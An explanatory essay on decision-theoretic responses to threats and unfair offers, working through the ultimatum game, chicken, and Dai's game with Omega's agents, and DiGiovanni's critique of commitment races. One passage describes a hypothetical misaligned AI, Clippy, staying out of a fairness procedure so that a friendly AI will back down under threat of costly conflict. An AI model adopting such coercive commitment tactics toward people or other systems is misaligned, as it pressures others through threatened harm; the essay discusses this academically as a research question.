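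According to Arbital's article *Ultimatum Game*, a CDT responder accepts even $1, because $1 is better than nothing. An EDT responder also accepts, because it has already seen the offer and its answer gives it no further evidence about what the offer will be. A proposer who knows this offers $1. An LDT responder considers that the proposer may have predicted its answer before choosing the offer, so it can gain by being an agent that rejects low offers.

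The simplest such policy is to reject any offer below $5. It gives the proposer no reason to offer less than half, but if the proposer does so anyway, perhaps because of an honest disagreement about what is fair, the responder gets nothing.

Yudkowsky gave a better rule in a later work of fiction, in which children divide 12 sweets. A child who is offered 5, when 6 would be fair, accepts with a probability slightly below 6/7. The proposer keeps 7 sweets if the offer succeeds, so it expects slightly less than

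7 × 6/7 = 6

and would have done better to offer an even split. A child who is offered 4 accepts with a probability slightly below 6/8, leaving a larger margin so that greedier proposals do a little worse. The aim is only to stop anyone gaining from an unfair offer. The children know this, so they don't resent a rejection.

In the $10 game, the responder accepts $4 with a probability just under 5/6. It expects about $3.33 instead of the nothing it would get by always refusing. People behave rather differently. *Ultimatum Game* reports acceptance rates from one experiment, which can be set beside the rule:

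| Offer | Rule accepts just under | People accepted | Proposer's average against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% (accepts always) | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 63% | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 56% | 20% | $1.80 |

People reject the lowest offers much more often than necessary to deter them. Their rejections make the even split the most profitable proposal, though it beats offering $4 by only six cents. Participants who scored well on a test of reflective thinking rewarded the unfair offer, accepting $4 about 92% of the time. A proposer would average $5.52 by offering them $4 and $4.95 by offering them $5.

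One reader suggested accepting any offer with a probability equal to the share offered. This also makes an even split the proposer's best choice, but it wastes much more than Yudkowsky's rule because it accepts $4 only 40% of the time and rejects even a fair offer half the time.

### Giving in most of the time

Mikhail Samin extended the rule to threats in general. You decide what a fair outcome would give the other player. If they demand more, you give in with a probability just low enough that their expected payoff is less than the fair amount.

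His worked example is a game of chicken in which both players get −100 if they crash and 0 if they both swerve. If only one swerves, that player gets −1 and the other gets 5. The players could toss a fair coin to decide who swerves, which would be worth 2 to each, and Samin takes this as the fair outcome. Now suppose the other driver commits to going straight. If you swerve with probability s, they expect

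5s − 100(1 − s) = 105s − 100

This is below 2 when s is below about 97.1%. Samin therefore swerves 97% of the time, which leaves the other driver with 1.85, less than they would have got by agreeing to the coin.

You expect −3.97 from this, compared with −100 for never swerving and −1 for always swerving. So by resisting, you lose about 3 points each time somebody makes the commitment, and you save 3 points each time somebody tosses the coin instead because of your policy. If you know nothing about the other player's payoffs, you can't calculate a safe probability. In that case, Samin advises refusing unless you have enough information to be sure that some small chance of giving in wouldn't encourage the threat.

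### A one-in-five chance of defection

The same method greatly reduces the cost of deterrence in Dai's game. Neither he nor Samin makes this calculation, but it needs only Dai's payoffs. Suppose Omega's agents defect with probability q when they read a causal program. An entrant that converts gets 6 if its opponent cooperates and 1 if its opponent defects, so it expects

6(1 − q) + q = 6 − 5q

It gets 5 by staying timeless and cooperating. Converting is therefore a mistake whenever q is above one-fifth.

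The drawback is that Omega's agents sometimes defect against each other. Their average against a causal program falls from 2.5 to 2.5 − 1.5q, or 2.2 when q is one-fifth. With these payoffs, it makes no difference whether they share one random number or each draw their own.

Let p again be the share of entrants who will be causal whatever the agents do, and suppose that the policy deters everybody else. With q only just above one-fifth, Omega's agents average about

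2.2p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 2.8p

which is better than the 2.5 they get by tolerating causal programs as long as p is below 25/28, or about 89%.

| Share of immovable natives | Always defect | Defect one time in five | Always tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 4.16 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 2.6 | 3.32 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 1.8 | 2.76 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.4 | 2.48 | 2.5 |

Dai thought the agents' threat would lack credibility if Omega mostly picked CDT agents. For this milder threat to lack credibility, about nine in ten of Omega's picks have to be CDT agents that can't change.

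The policy also takes away the natives' advantage over a timeless entrant. A native now expects 5 or slightly less, while a timeless agent in its place would get 5. Dai had suggested that people who don't yet follow TDT might have reason not to adopt it, but this entrant would lose nothing by adopting it. (The native still does better than Omega's agents do when they face it.)

If Omega's agents treat all programs that play D alike, an entrant that defects gets 6 − 5q whichever decision theory it runs. The game is then decision-determined, and a timeless entrant would gain nothing by disguising itself as a native.

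To use this policy, Omega's agents need a source of randomness that the entrant can't predict, because the entrant knows how they work. If they used a calculation that the entrant could do first, it would convert only when the answer was "cooperate". They also need to be able to stick to the policy, so it suits updateless agents or agents built to follow it, but not TDT agents that update on the entrant's code.

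A mild threat is also cheaper to test. Suppose the entrant isn't sure about the policy and thinks there is a probability t that the agents will tolerate it after all. Converting is then worth 6 − 5q(1 − t), and the agents need

q > 1 ÷ 5(1 − t)

to deter it. If the entrant puts t at one-half, they have to defect at least 40% of the time, and the policy is worth having only when natives are fewer than about 81% of entrants.

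Random defection doesn't help in cousin_it's population, where neighbours can't see each other's code. If timeless agents defect with probability q against everyone, they hurt each other as well as Bob, and his lead over them falls only from 1 to 1 − q. Omega's agents don't know whom they are facing either, but they know the entrant's program, so they can choose not to defect when the entrant is timeless.

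### Boulders in the road

Samin recommended responding to a stone marked "Threat" as you would to any other threatener, even if the stone's behaviour doesn't seem to depend on yours. A reader objected that if a boulder rolls towards your car, you should obviously swerve. The same goes for an animal that is too stupid to predict you. But if timeless agents swerve for boulders, other agents have a reason to make themselves look like boulders.

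Samin answered that he had used "stone" to mean a player with fixed behaviour in a game with known payoffs. A timeless agent should swerve for a natural boulder, because its swerving doesn't lead to more boulders, but not for one that somebody put there in the hope that drivers would swerve.

On this view, Omega's agents should resist an entrant that became causal to exploit them, but not one that was causal from the start. The first entrant changed its code because it expected the agents to cooperate. An entrant that was always causal would be causal however the agents responded, just as a boulder would roll down a hill even if nobody ever swerved.

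The distinction is sensible, but Omega's agents can't apply it, because the rewrite hides the convert's history. They have to respond to both kinds of boulder in the same way, and the best response depends on how common each kind would be.

The same reasoning applies to boulders in the road. Suppose a share n of them are natural and other drivers would stage the rest, but those drivers will agree to toss a coin instead if they know you swerve only 97% of the time. You then average 2(1 − n) − 3.97n, compared with −1 for always swerving, so resisting is better when less than about half of the boulders are natural. In Dai's game the threshold is 89%, because mutual defection is much less bad for Omega's agents than a crash is for a driver. Nearly all boulders in real roads are natural, so you should swerve.

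Cousin_it's Bob is harder to classify. He didn't choose CDT to exploit anyone, so he resembles a natural boulder, but tolerating him produces more agents like him, even though none of them planned it. If the reason for resisting is to avoid encouraging exploitation, it shouldn't matter much whether the encouragement works through an agent's plans or through natural selection.

### Is the retaliation a threat too?

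An entrant that has learned not to reward threats might argue that it should ignore Omega's agents because they are threatening it. They will defect if it converts, even though they will lose by doing so, and they have this policy only to influence its choice.

A common test for a threat is whether carrying it out would leave the person who makes it worse off. A bank that says it will repossess your house unless you pay the mortgage would want to repossess anyway if you didn't pay, so it is promising to act in its own interest, and it makes sense to believe it and pay. By this test, Omega's agents aren't making a threat in the version where they know whom they face, because defecting against a known defector is their best move. In Dai's own version, they are making a threat, because they give up 1.5 whenever they defect against a causal program.

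But the entrant's vow also fails the test. If it converts and the agents defect, it gets 1 when it could have had 5. Once it is causal, it loses nothing by playing D, so the test has to cover its decision to rewrite itself as well as the resulting program. In Samin's account of threats, an agent's preference for doing something harmful doesn't excuse it if an earlier agent adopted the preference in order to influence you.

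Another test is to consider what each side would do if the other were a rock. Someone on LessWrong tried this on a contract to build a car for £100. The contract doesn't specify the colour, since black paint costs £1, green costs £150 and the buyer much prefers black. The builder then commits to painting the car green unless the buyer pays another £10. A commenter called this blackmail, because the builder would have no motive to use green paint if the buyer were a rock. Someone replied that there are different kinds of rock, and asked what would happen if the buyer were an automatic device that always answered "I'll paint it green" with an offer of £10.

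The same problem comes up in Dai's game. If the entrant were a rock that was always causal, Omega's agents would have no reason to defect against it. If the agents were rocks that always defected against causal programs, the entrant would have no reason to convert. To call one side the threatener, you have to choose which side's behaviour counts as normal.

A better defence of the agents is that they are refusing to reward an unfair demand. The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are symmetric, so 5 each is a natural fair outcome. An entrant that converts wants 6 for itself and leaves Omega's agents with 2.5. If the agents defect slightly more than one time in five, the entrant's payoff falls to just under the 5 it would have got by cooperating. This looks like a responder turning down part of an unfair split. Always defecting has the same purpose, but it cuts the entrant's payoff to 1 and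 looks much more like a threat.

This defence works only if the entrant agrees about what is fair. Suppose it thinks causal players are the normal case, so that Omega's agents are entitled to 2.5 and are using a threat to get more. It can then apply Samin's rule to *them*. It stays timeless with some probability s, chosen so that they don't gain by having the policy. With q at one-fifth they expect

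5s + 2.2(1 − s) = 2.2 + 2.8s

which is below 2.5 when s is below about 11%. So the entrant converts at least 89% of the time. At these limits it averages 5 and Omega's agents average 2.5. The entrant would have got the same 5 by always staying timeless, and the agents would have got 5 instead of 2.5. Each side has followed a rule for not rewarding threats, and together they have wasted half of the agents' payoff.

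### Opponents who follow the same advice

Anthony DiGiovanni, who studies conflict between AI systems, makes this objection in general form in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). He considers agents that demand a fair share and reject unfair offers in proportion to how unfair they are. This policy prevents conflict if almost everyone adopts it, or if opponents observe it and choose their best response, but he doubts both assumptions.

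You don't adjust your fair policy to suit your opponent, because they could exploit that. But an opponent that wants more than a fair share can reason the same way and make an unconditional demand without first finding out what you would do. This is the gamble behind commitment races, and it can look reasonable to an agent that expects most others to give in.

Samin's rule is fairly gentle on such an opponent, since you still give in most of the time. The loss depends on how far apart the two sides' ideas of fairness are and on whether both randomise, as the entrant and Omega's agents do above. One reader worried that in complicated real negotiations the rule might waste almost as much as never giving in, unless people revised their ideas of fairness after repeated rejections. But an agent that revises its idea of fairness under pressure can be exploited again.

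In 2013 Yudkowsky proposed a version without random numbers. If two players disagree about what is fair, each moves down a list of outcomes that get worse for both, until they find one that both accept. The payoffs might be (100, 100), then (98, 99), then (96, 98). Neither player gains by starting with a greedier idea of fairness, and they avoid a fight.

DiGiovanni replies that a player might refuse to take part in the procedure. In his example, a misaligned AI called Clippy expects a human-friendly AI called Friendly to back down if a costly fight is the only alternative. If Clippy joins the procedure, a fight is no longer likely and Friendly can safely ask for more, so Clippy stays out. Friendly could promise that the procedure won't lead it to demand more, but Clippy would have to know what Friendly would have demanded without the procedure to check that promise.

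Some people expect capable agents to avoid these problems because they will all reason alike. Each would see that if it demands too much, the other will too, so neither should. This works only if their decisions are very closely linked, and DiGiovanni thinks they usually won't be. Two agents may accept the same decision theory and still describe the problem differently, notice different evidence or calculate with different shortcuts. They may also face important negotiations long before they are capable enough to converge on a single best method, if there is one.

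A commenter answered that a close link isn't necessary. You might read your opponent's code and see that it will reject a greedy demand, or you might know from experience that most agents accept only roughly fair ones. DiGiovanni agreed that both were possible, but pointed out that the first argument works equally well for an agent that has committed to a greedy demand and shows you its code.

Doubts about linked decisions matter less for the one-in-five policy in Dai's game. The entrant only has to know the policy and respond to it, and even a causal agent can do that, because its new code will cause the agents to cooperate or defect. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that people who recommend refusing blackmail have been working on "commitment theory" rather than a rival to CDT. That description fits this case quite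 well, since a causal designer building Omega's agents could give them the same policy if future entrants would be able to read it.

The link matters more for the entrant's vow, which works only if enough other entrants would make the same vow. A single entrant that knows Omega's agents will defect more than 20% of the time should stay timeless.

Refusals may win more often than threats, since targets can cooperate in resisting a threatener and more agents will accept a fair demand than an extreme one. DiGiovanni expects smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, although he finds the usual arguments for this overconfident. But nobody has derived the policy from a decision theory. When a reader asked Samin for a formal version of LDT that yields his results, someone else recalled Yudkowsky saying at a party that this was an open problem.
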